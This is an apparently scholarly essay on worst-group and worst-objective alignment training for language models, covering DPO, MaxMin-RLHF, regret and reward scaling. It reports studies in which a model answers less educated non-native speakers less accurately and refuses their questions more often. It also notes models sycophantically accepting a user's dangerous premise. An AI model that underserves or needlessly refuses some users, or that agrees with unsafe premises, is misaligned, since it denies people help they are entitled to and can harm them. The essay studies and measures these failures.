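Letting a model know which group a user belongs to doesn't always help the worst-off users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and a long or short one at 0. If the model can't tell the types apart, it does best on the worst-group target by giving everyone the medium summary, which all three types value at 1. If it can, the first two types get 4, but the third still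 gets 1.

Shirali and colleagues use this example to criticise DPO. When trained on anonymous comparisons, DPO also favours the medium summary, which beats each alternative 50.3% to 49.7%. They call this "mediocrity promotion" because the long and short summaries both have a higher average value. But the medium summary is the right choice under the worst-group target.

How a provider offers a model often determines whether the model can distinguish groups of users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots that remember each account holder with open-weight models and anonymous access, where the only information about the user comes from the prompt. In a market of providers with their own agendas, anonymous models can end up giving users almost no useful information, even under conditions in which competition makes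 personalised models serve every user well.

### Measured gaps between users

Language and fluency are usually visible in the prompt, so a model can adapt to its users but can also treat some of them worse. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user in front of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they wrote biographies of one person from the United States and one from Iran, changing only the person's education between versions. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, answered correctly. Without a biography it got 95.6% right.

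| User's country | High education | Low education |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 94.1 | 91.7 |
| Iran | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Claude scored about 2 points lower when the American user was less educated, and about 25 points lower when the Iranian user was. Averaging over education would put Iran at 82%, which hides the low score for the less educated user. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Claude scored about 80% with other biographies of less educated Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. Across all the experiments, Claude refused almost 11% of questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

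In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested newer models without the biographies. They took writing requests that real users had sent in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English at four levels of skill on each of five dimensions, including vocabulary, organisation and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale.

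One extra level of skill on one dimension was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points. Making the answering model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. If the effect is linear, as the regression assumes, going from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential dimension is associated with the same gain as making the model a hundred times larger. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror poor organisation and a limited vocabulary.

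Some of this gap may have little to do with fluency. At the lowest level of the "content" dimension, the translator had instructions to make the ideas vague or insufficient, while the grader saw a full translation of the original request. A model could therefore lose points for omitting details it never received. The grader's scores also agreed only moderately with those of two human judges (correlation 0.55). The study simulated writers with one first language and covered only the first reply, so it can't show how much users recover by rephrasing.

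Safety gaps between languages have narrowed in the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reruns an older ten-language test of harmful requests on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) still finds a gap in knowledge. On questions unrelated to any culture, models did better in English than in the local language for all 13 languages tested, even French and Chinese. Speakers of other languages can therefore be as safe as English speakers and still get worse answers.

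A science question has the same correct answer for everyone, so these gaps don't reflect disagreement about what a good answer is. A model can improve for less educated users without giving anyone else a worse answer, unless it runs short of capacity or training time.

### Prompts sorted by difficulty

Some worst-group training involves no users. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by difficulty. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm records how often at least one of eight attempts is correct. Problems with similar recent success rates form a group, and a problem changes groups as the model gets better at it.

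Panaganti and colleagues set up two games on these groups, each with its own adversary. In Prompt-GDRO, the adversary gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, much as in group robust preference optimization. In Rollout-GDRO, the adversary changes how many answers the model samples for each problem, while keeping the average at four. Extra samples are most useful where the training signal is noisy. They prove that total noise is lowest when the number of samples is proportional to the square root of a group's variance, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many samples.

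The baseline is group relative policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that grades each answer against the model's other answers to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Starting model | Baseline | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
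| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods helped at every size, though Panaganti and colleagues didn't try them together. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised the worst group's single-attempt accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%.

It is less clear that Prompt-GDRO's weights follow difficulty. The baseline algorithm subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward, so the differences sum to zero whether the problem is easy or hard. According to the paper's formulas, at the start of each update the loss that sets the weights therefore consists only of the KL penalty. Apart from that penalty, a problem the model always fails has the same loss as one it always solves.

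The results also don't show that any person is better served, because the data don't record who would ask which problem. Suppose nine-tenths of the hard problems come from English speakers and the rest from Swahili speakers. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the English speakers' problems but falls from 30% to 20% on the Swahili speakers', accuracy at the worst difficulty level rises from 39% to 47% even though the worst-off users get fewer correct answers.

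### Helpful and harmful prompt sets

A group of prompts is easiest to mistake for an objective when the two share a name. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using their method for sets of "helpful" and "harmful" examples as well as for groups of people. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, report separate results for harmful and helpful prompts from Anthropic's preference data. But they asked human judges the same question for both sets, which answer was more useful, harmless and of higher quality, so the result for harmful prompts combines several objectives.

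A model's scores fit in a table with a row for each set of prompts (harmful and ordinary requests) and a column for each objective (helpfulness and harmlessness). The harmful-request row and the harmlessness column share only one cell, the harmlessness of answers to harmful requests. Many evaluations grade harmful requests only for harmlessness and ordinary requests only for helpfulness, so they fill in two of the four cells. Each row and each column then contains one score, so the lowest group score and the lowest objective score are the same.

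Whether a model answers ordinary requests safely can matter more than the categories developers usually measure. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. It refuses all 10,000 harmful requests but gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of its other answers, which makes 4,950 harmful answers. Another model complies with 10% of the harmful requests but gives dangerous advice in only 0.1% of its other answers, which makes 1,990 harmful answers, less than half as many.

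Tests that count refusals miss many such answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual safety benchmarks overlook conversations in which a model implicitly agrees with a user's dangerous premise. For example, a user who wrongly believes two medicines are safe to combine may ask only when to take them, and a straightforward answer to this ordinary-looking question is harmful.

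Balancing the two sets of prompts is also easier than balancing the two objectives. The model can usually distinguish the two sets, so it can refuse a request for a weapon and help with a cover letter. This doesn't help when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on the same prompt, as in the earlier question about which animals one can hunt for fun.

### Groups inferred without labels

Developers often don't know which group a prompt or comparison came from. Zheng and colleagues have a classifier divide the training conversations into two groups so that the groups' average rewards are as far apart as possible. The policy then learns to maximise the overall average reward minus a multiple of the variance between the groups. Training alternates between the two steps.

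The groups that emerged were simple and difficult conversations. Reward rose quickly but erratically for the simple ones and slowly but steadily for the difficult ones. The rule should produce this split, since the widest gap in reward is likely to reflect difficulty. A community of users who get slightly worse answers to everything could be spread across both groups.

The method improved the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Human judges compared them with answers from a model trained by PPO with a KL penalty. On harmful prompts, the judges preferred the method's answers 38.7% of the time and the PPO model's 25.8% of the time. On helpful prompts, the figures were 28.5% and 10.8%. These results cover all users together, so they don't show which users benefited.

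Penalising variance can also make one group worse off without helping the other. If two equal-sized groups have average rewards of 9 and 5, the mean is 7 and the variance is 4. With a multiplier of 1 on the variance, the policy scores 7 minus 4, or 3. A policy that gives both groups 5 has no variance and scores 5, so training would select it. The two policies would tie if the objective were to maximise the minimum, which is 5 in both cases.

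MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from people's choices instead, so its groups are closer to differences between people. But it needs several choices from each user. An even split in anonymous comparisons between answers A and B could mean that half the users always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that nobody cares and everyone picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no statistical method can separate these cases, because anonymous two-way choices don't contain the necessary information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses collecting richer feedback as a remedy, for example by offering a third response besides the two answers.

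Asking the same person twice also helps. Users with fixed tastes would make the same choice both times, while users who pick at random would do so only half the time. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another from the same user is enough to partially correct DPO.

Grouping users by their preferences can miss the worst-off users even when the grouping is correct. MaxMin-RLHF would put an English speaker and a Swahili speaker who like the same kinds of answer in the same group, even if the model is much worse in Swahili than in English.

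### The individual inside the group

A group average can hide large errors for its members. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose a certain option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 points for each, yet its overall prediction of 50% is correct. Errors can cancel in the same way among the members of a single group.

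Brodkey and colleagues measure disagreement within a group by comparing the average value members would get from their own favourite answers with the average they would get from the best single answer for the group. If nine-tenths of a group value an answer at 1, and the rest value it at 0 and another at 1, the averages are 1 and 0.9. When the difference is small and there is enough data, their method brings the group's average close to that of the best single answer. But in this example, that answer would still give a tenth of the members nothing.

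Dividing people more finely reduces the problem but creates others. A user can belong to several groups at once, such as nurses, Swahili speakers and pensioners, but receives only one answer. Training separately for every combination would take too much data, so Brodkey and colleagues train one policy to do well for every listed group. The number of comparisons this requires grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group's share shrinks.

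One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Each group's result was the average rating it could get from its best fixed choice divided by the rating it actually got, so a ratio of 1 matches that choice and higher ratios are worse. The worst group's ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored the groups.

Smaller groups also make it harder to tell who is worst off. Wu and Bodhwani warn that narrow groups may rest on very few respondents. Suppose a model gives good answers 70% of the time to each of 100 small groups, and the developer checks 25 answers per group. By chance alone, the lowest measured score will usually be below 50%. Worst-group training would then give extra weight to a group that the model serves as well as any other. Measurements for a single person are noisier still, unless that person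 has left a long record of choices.

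## What decides which score counts as the worst?

Which score is lowest depends on the scale as well as the model. Suppose a model scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, so harmlessness is the weaker objective. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so adding 3 points to every answer's harmlessness reward fits the human comparisons equally well. The model then scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and helpfulness is the weaker objective.

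Adding a constant to one of the scores can also change which model wins. Suppose model T scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and model U scores 1.4 and 1.5. U has the higher minimum, 1.4 to 1. If 3 is added to both models' harmlessness scores, T has the higher minimum, 2 to 1.4. T has the higher average in both cases, because the constant raises both averages equally. The choice of zero point therefore matters for max-min training but not for ordinary training on the average.

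The main test of RMOD is vulnerable to this problem because Son and colleagues compared raw scores from two separate reward models. Harmlessness came out as the weaker objective, but a different constant in its reward model could have made it the stronger one. Wang and colleagues point out that this constant can differ between prompts, so the weakest objective may change from prompt to prompt because of the constant alone.

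### Putting scores on a common scale

One fix is to subtract the reference model's score, so that zero means no improvement from training. This treats everyone as equally well off at the start. If training raises the score for Swahili speakers from 40 to 50 and for English speakers from 90 to 95, the gains are 10 and 5, and the English speakers count as worst off. The DPO loss has the same problem, since it starts at the same value for every group.

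A developer can instead subtract the score of a good-enough reference answer, as Wang and colleagues do. When they trained for helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the answers' scores as the reference. When they trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They kept it above the median because a weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

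Rescaling adjusts the size of the units in which rewards are measured. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalises each reward by the past rewards of users with similar preferences, and reports faster learning and higher average rewards than the standard algorithm. This assumes that a typical difference between answers matters equally to everyone. If nurses' rewards range from 0 to 10 and students' from 4.9 to 5.1, the students may barely care which answer they get, but after rescaling their preferences count as much as the nurses'. If the average of a group's past rewards stays close to its current average, the group's normalised average stays near zero. When this is true of every group, the normalised averages no longer show which group is worse off.

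A developer can't determine from comparisons alone how much rescaling is right. If one group picks the better answer 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the first group's reward lead for that answer is half as large. Members of the first group may care half as much, or they may care equally and choose less carefully. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same amount of noise.

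Win rates need neither a zero point nor a unit, because they only measure how often a model's answer beats a reference answer. But they don't measure how much each win is worth. Suppose 17% of a group value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 83% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Suppose also that their choices are noisy, so people with a strong preference follow it 98% of the time and people with a weak one 60% of the time. Each answer then wins about half the comparisons, although A is worth 0.17 on average and B only 0.083.

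This construction comes from earlier work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang. Brodkey and colleagues use it to prove that, at this noise level and with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a group more than about 48% of the value of its best fixed choice.

Groups of users are easier to compare when scores mean something on their own, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. To compare objectives such as helpfulness and safety, the developer still has to decide how many unhelpful answers are as bad as one dangerous answer.

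### Loss, reward and regret

Group robust preference optimization treats the group with the highest loss as the worst, while MaxMin-RLHF uses the lowest reward. A third measure is *regret*, the difference between the best score a group could have had and the score it gets.

Loss is misleading when some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose the members of group 1 split 50/50 between two answers, and the members of group 2 split 90/10. Even a perfect model would have an average log loss of 0.693 on group 1, compared with 0.325 on group 2. Training on the worst loss can therefore keep adding weight to group 1 when there is nothing left to learn about it.

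If the model must make the same prediction for both groups, predicting 50% minimises the highest loss. Both groups then have a loss of 0.693, and the model has learned nothing about group 2, whose loss is 0.37 above its minimum. Minimising the worst regret instead gives a prediction of 71.5%, which leaves each group's loss 0.10 above its own minimum. A model that can tell the groups apart could fit both perfectly, but the worst-loss target gives it no incentive to, because once group 1's loss is 0.693, the highest loss is the same for any group 2 loss up to 0.693.

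*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with a similar cause, in which minimising the worst loss leaves a worst regret of 0.21 when 0.03 was possible. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), switching to regret requires only a simple change to the group DRO algorithm. But the developer also has to estimate the best score achievable for each group, which is difficult for small groups.

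Regret also solves the problem of the arbitrary zero. Adding 3 to a reward raises both the achieved score and the best achievable score by 3, so the difference between them stays the same. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with regret. The units still have to be comparable across the scores. In one paper, Chakraborty and colleagues state their impossibility result in terms of each group's regret, but their algorithm raises the reward of the group with the lowest reward, which may not be the one with the highest regret.

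Using regret can also make poor service look acceptable. Suppose a model scores 58 for Swahili speakers and 88 for English speakers, while models trained only for each group would score 60 and 95. The English speakers have the larger regret, 7 against 2. But the Swahili limit may be 60 only because the developer collected too little Swahili data. If both groups could reach 100 with enough data, the regrets would be 42 for Swahili speakers and 12 for English speakers.

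Which group counts as worst off depends on the benchmark. Agarwal and Zhang compare each group's loss with that of the best model available, so they exclude any loss that even this model would incur. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts the Bayes risk, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so it excludes only the loss due to true unpredictability.

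Even with the right benchmark, regret isn't always the better guide. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with losses like these:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the worst regret selects Y, although Z is almost as good for group 1 and far better for group 2. Group 1's regret is measured against X, which neither rule would choose. Agarwal and Zhang consider Z arguably the right choice, and it has the lowest worst-group loss.

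Objectives with a low maximum score cause the same problem as groups that are hard to predict. Suppose one objective is the share of answers that cite a source, and only 30% of questions have a source to cite. One model scores 0.29 on citations and 0.90 on accuracy, and another scores 0.30 and 0.40. The max-min rule selects the second model, which cites a source in one more answer per hundred but is 0.50 less accurate. If the best achievable accuracy is 0.95, the worst regret, meaning the largest gap between a score and the best achievable score, is 0.05 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. Low regret is not enough for harmlessness, because a model can be too dangerous to release even if no available model is safer.

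### Regret when the reward model may be wrong

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies regret to errors in the reward model. Standard robust training picks the policy with the highest reward under the worst plausible errors. In the paper's setting, this amounts to penalising the largest probability that the policy gives to any one answer. The regret version compares the policy with the best policy under the same errors.

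Suppose the reward model scores three answers 1, 0.8 and 0, and its errors on them add up to at most 1 point. Under standard robust training, the trained model gives each of the two top-scoring answers half the time. Under the regret version, it gives the top answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, which makes more use of the ranking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the reward model ranks every answer correctly, the true reward is at least as high under the regret version as under the standard one.

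They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using a separate reward model to measure improvement over the starting model. The table shows the highest score each method reached during training, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, simple version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

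Both regret versions beat worst-case reward by a wide margin. Only the full version, which spreads its correction over several sampled answers and allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from the starting model, also beat training with no allowance for errors. The experiment had no groups or separate objectives, so it shows that regret can make robust training less pessimistic, but not that it would serve the worst-off users better.

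### A bad average or a bad answer

Averaging over a policy's individual answers before taking the minimum can give a different result from taking the minimum first, just as it can for groups. For example, a policy might give two answers equally often, one scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other scoring 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each objective, so the minimum is 0.5. Taking the minimum first gives 0 for each answer, so the average is 0.

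In multi-objective reinforcement learning, *scalarised expected returns* means averaging each objective over outcomes and then combining the averages, while *expected scalarised returns* means combining the objectives within each outcome and then averaging the results. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first when users benefit from a policy over many uses, and the second when they use it only once. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that may cure a patient but has side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

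For groups, it often makes sense to average each group's scores across answers before taking the minimum. Suppose some users want long summaries, others want short ones, and the model can't tell who is who. If it alternates, both groups get what they want half the time, which may be fair over many requests. Taking the minimum within each answer would give this policy a score of zero, so a medium-length summary every time would score higher, even if everyone valued it at only 0.1. When each group sends its own prompts, a minimum over groups within one answer has no clear meaning, because only one group receives the answer.

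Alternating is much worse when the scores are for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that gives detailed but dangerous advice about mixing medicines half the time and refuses to discuss the subject the other half is unsafe, because refusing one user doesn't undo the harm to another. A developer who wants every answer to be both safe and useful needs to take the lower of the two scores for each answer.

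In a conversation, the worst score can be picked for each reply or from the totals over the whole conversation. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes applying the rule at every step, which suits cases where a dangerous combination of scores matters even for a moment. In a conversation, a step could be a single reply. If one reply scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the next scores 0 and 1, each objective totals 1, so the conversation looks balanced even though the first reply was harmful.

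The minimum within an answer is the easiest to train for, because the developer can use the lower of the two scores as the reward and train as usual. A minimum of averages is harder because it needs weights that change during training. A minimum over whole conversations is harder still, because the best next reply depends on how the earlier ones scored. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains policies that change over time, because fixed policies can be far from optimal for this kind of target.

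The table shows where the main methods take the minimum. For Xiong and Singh's rule, it includes the strictest version, which is the limit of their power mean. They show that this version can come close to the best possible minimum of average rewards, after the KL penalty.

| Method | Minimum over | Where the method takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimization | Groups | After averaging the loss over each group's comparisons |
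| MaxMin-RLHF | Groups | After averaging each group's reward over prompts and answers |
| Xiong and Singh, strictest rule | Objectives | After averaging each reward over prompts and answers |
| Fast RL | Objectives | After averaging each reward over a batch |
| RMOD | Objectives | At each block of an answer, after averaging over possible continuations |
| Summed log-sigmoid rewards | Objectives | Within each finished answer, as a softened minimum |
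| Choosing the sample with the highest minimum reward | Objectives | Within each finished answer |

Fast RL could therefore produce a policy that alternates between harmful and useless answers, as long as the average scores were balanced. RMOD is less likely to do so because it rebalances the objectives within each answer. Its evaluation is stricter than its training target, since the win rate compares the lower of two scores for each answer. A method can look better or worse because its evaluation takes the minimum at a different point than its training does.

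### How much of a worst-group gain is real?

A gain in the lowest score may also be due to chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this for prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. They used three classification tasks. In CivilComments, the model judges whether a comment is toxic, and comments are grouped by the identity they mention. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are based on genre. The third task is detecting toxic comments in six languages.

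They ran each prompt on Gemma 3 12B and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels. To estimate the largest gain that luck alone would produce, they resampled the test examples 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's measured gain so that no prompt was truly better than the original, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. The table gives gains in percentage points.

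| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres | 6 languages |
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain in the lowest group score | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from chance alone | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Best gain for the initially worst group | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

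On CivilComments, the best gain was smaller than chance alone would produce on average. Only the MultiNLI gain was clearly larger than chance would produce. The prompts changed the model's behaviour on CivilComments mostly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic, and none significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test.

The lowest score can also understate a real improvement. In the multilingual task, Amharic was the worst language under the original prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One new prompt raised Amharic by a significant 6.1 points, but the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points because German, which fell slightly and within the range of chance, became the worst language. Another prompt raised Amharic by 5.5 points and the lowest score by 3.4. Which prompt looks better depends on whether the aim is to help the group that started out worst or to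 raise the lowest score of any group.

Flagging more comments doesn't fully explain the 6.1-point gain. Marchenko and Somov also tried simple edits that made the original prompt stricter or more lenient. At about the same rate of false alarms, accuracy on Amharic was 5.1 points higher with the new prompt than with the best of these edits.

The lowest group's score is noisier than the score on the whole test, because each group contains only part of the test data. Across the three tasks, the gain expected from chance was about three times as large for the lowest group as for the whole test. On CivilComments, the group that scored lowest in the original data remained lowest in fewer than half of the resamples.

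Dividing the same data into more groups makes real gains harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov randomly split the MultiNLI examples into groups without changing the model's answers. Of the 22 prompts written by the optimisers, 17 showed a significant gain with a single group, but typically none did with ten random groups. A developer who adds groups to protect more users therefore needs a larger test.

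Four prompts, two for Amharic and two for a MultiNLI genre, significantly improved Gemma's results on the group that was initially worst. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, two models that were about as accurate as Gemma when all three used the original prompts. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The prompts seem to have corrected errors specific to Gemma.

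These experiments used classification tasks and left the model's parameters unchanged. The selection and noise problems apply equally to trained models, because they come from picking the best of many candidates and the lowest-scoring of many groups. The failure to transfer is less general, since it involves four prompts and two other models. The closest equivalent test for a training method would be to repeat the training on a different starting model.

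### Reporting a worst-case gain

Suppose a developer announces that a new training method raised the lowest group score from 72% to 75%. If she tested ten models on 400 answers per group, each group's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If all ten models were really at 72% for a particular group and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 75.5% by luck. Testing every model on the same questions would reduce this effect, but to judge her announcement, readers need to know how many models she tried and how much the best would gain by chance. She can avoid most of the problem by choosing the model on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

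She should also publish every group's scores before and after training, with margins of error. Readers can then see whether the group that started at 72% improved, or whether another group now scores lowest. They can judge how far to trust the minimum from the number of groups and how often the same one comes last under resampling. Marchenko and Somov recommend seven such checks. Six need only the predictions a developer already has, and the seventh, a test on another model, cost them less than $2.50 per task.

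The developer should define the score in the same announcement. If the 75% is a win rate, readers need to know what the model was compared with, and if it is a reward, how she set its zero point and units. An estimate of the best score each group could reach, and how she obtained it, would show whether a low score reflects neglect or a limit that more training can't remove. If she reports a gain in the weakest objective, she should also give the share of answers that fall below an acceptable level on at least one objective. Two models can both average 75% on helpfulness and 75% on harmlessness, even if one gives answers that are both helpful and harmless 75% of the time and the other only 50% of the time.

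## Where does published work mix the two up?

Papers on max-min training sometimes describe a minimum over objectives as protection for groups of users, or a minimum over groups as balance between objectives. The formula is the same in both cases, a minimum over a list of reward functions, so readers have to find out where the rewards came from to tell whether each one represents a kind of person or a kind of behaviour.

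### Users who want one thing each

MaxMin-RLHF takes its minimum over groups of users, and Chakraborty and colleagues present it as a way to serve minorities. In their GPT-2 test, however, they used a single automatic measure to decide each group's preferred film reviews: a classifier's sentiment score for the majority and brevity for the minority. The worst-off group is therefore always the one whose objective scores lowest. A developer who simply wanted positive, short reviews would have trained on the same minimum.

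The groups' sizes affect only the baseline, whose reward was fitted to the pooled data and largely ignored length because 80% of the simulated users cared about sentiment. A developer balancing two objectives would more naturally compare max-min training with equal weights on two separate rewards, but the test doesn't include that comparison. It does show that max-min training can improve results on an objective that a pooled reward gives little weight.

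The larger test, in which GPT-4 simulated the users, has a similar design. Each group of users followed one instruction. In the first pair of groups, one wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second pair, one wanted concise answers and the other very informative ones. In the third, one wanted friendly, funny answers and the other unfriendly ones. No user had to weigh two preferences against each other, so if each instruction counts as an objective, the worst-off group again corresponds to the weakest objective.

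However, the instructions in each pair are roughly opposite ends of one trait. One could treat reading level as a single objective on which the two groups have opposite standards. With only one objective, the worst-objective target would reduce to the plain average over users. Whether the two targets coincide here depends on how one lists the objectives.

The results suggest that the users' wishes weren't exact opposites in practice. If GPT-4 had judged the same answers by exactly opposite standards, with no ties, the two groups' win rates would have added up to 100%. Under max-min training they added up to 117.5%, 110.5% and 113.3% for the three pairs. GPT-4 may have rewarded general quality as well as the trait, or the model may have given the two groups different answers. Chance could also explain part of the excess.

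The two targets can lead to different choices of model when users have mixed priorities, as in the film-review test by Mukherjee and colleagues. The majority there wanted only brevity, while the minority gave positive sentiment 70% of the weight and brevity 30%. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on sentiment and 0.9 on brevity, and another scores 0.6 on both. The minority is the worst-off group under the first model, with a score of 0.62, while both groups score 0.60 under the second. The first model is therefore better for the worst-off group, even though the second has the higher score on its worst objective.

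### "Groups" of reward models

In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024) aim to serve users who weight criteria such as harmlessness and conciseness differently. Their "group" is a set of reward models, one for each criterion. The language model writes $K$ complete answers, and the method picks the one whose lowest reward is highest.

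Only the unknown-weights argument connects this rule to users. The rule therefore gives no guarantee to people with a different idea of harmlessness, or to those who write in a language the model handles badly.

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding develops the same idea, and Son and colleagues call its rewards objectives. But they also list "group value functions" among the algorithm's inputs, and in an appendix they describe its weights as "optimized for group robustness". The result they prove there is about objectives. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and no objective with zero weight has a lower one. Otherwise the opponent could lower the weighted score by moving weight to an objective with a lower value.

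Son and colleagues also describe other people's methods both ways. In their 2025 preprint, they say that MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization are robust over "a group of attributes". In an appendix to the later version, they correctly say that MaxMin-RLHF concerns groups of users and is "not directly comparable".

Shared authorship probably explains some of this vocabulary. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding shares all six of its authors with the 2024 workshop paper. Two of them, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and Ilija Bogunovic, had worked on group robust preference optimization, where the groups are usually people.

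### Groups of data

Ramesh and colleagues propose group robust preference optimization for groups of people, for helpful and harmful examples, and for subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. They note that such sets of prompts usually don't overlap. They deliberately generalise beyond people, and their formula allows this because it minimises the highest loss over any collections of comparisons.

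However, their stated aim of ensuring that no group is "disproportionately disadvantaged" is harder to apply to groups of questions or requests. Chemistry questions can't be disadvantaged, and the students who ask them may also ask about physics. For harmful requests, a better score often means a firmer refusal, which protects other people from the sender. The language model experiment used survey answers from five countries, so it supports the claim about groups of people but doesn't test the other uses.

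### Fairness between rewards

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as seeking "more equitable alignment across objectives" and as a method that "prioritizes the worst-performing reward dimension, thereby respecting diverse user preferences". The inference from reward dimensions to user preferences requires the assumptions of the unknown-weights argument. The description fits the film-review test, where groups and objectives coincide, but not the algorithm, which sorts people into groups by their choices.

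Their own method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), starts with a separate policy $\pi_k$ for each objective and combines them without further reinforcement learning:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The exponents $\lambda_k$ are the least favourable weights. The tests combine positive sentiment with conciseness on a 3-billion-parameter model, and combine three objectives for a helpful assistant on a 7-billion-parameter model. They can therefore show a better balance between objectives, but not that any group of users is better off.

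MPO also has a different target from MaxMin-RLHF. Before taking the minimum, Wang and colleagues subtract

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

from each reward. They introduce this as a normalisation that puts the rewards on a common scale. But the amount they subtract is also the highest reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve on that objective. What remains is the regret with a minus sign, so MPO minimises the worst regret, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward.

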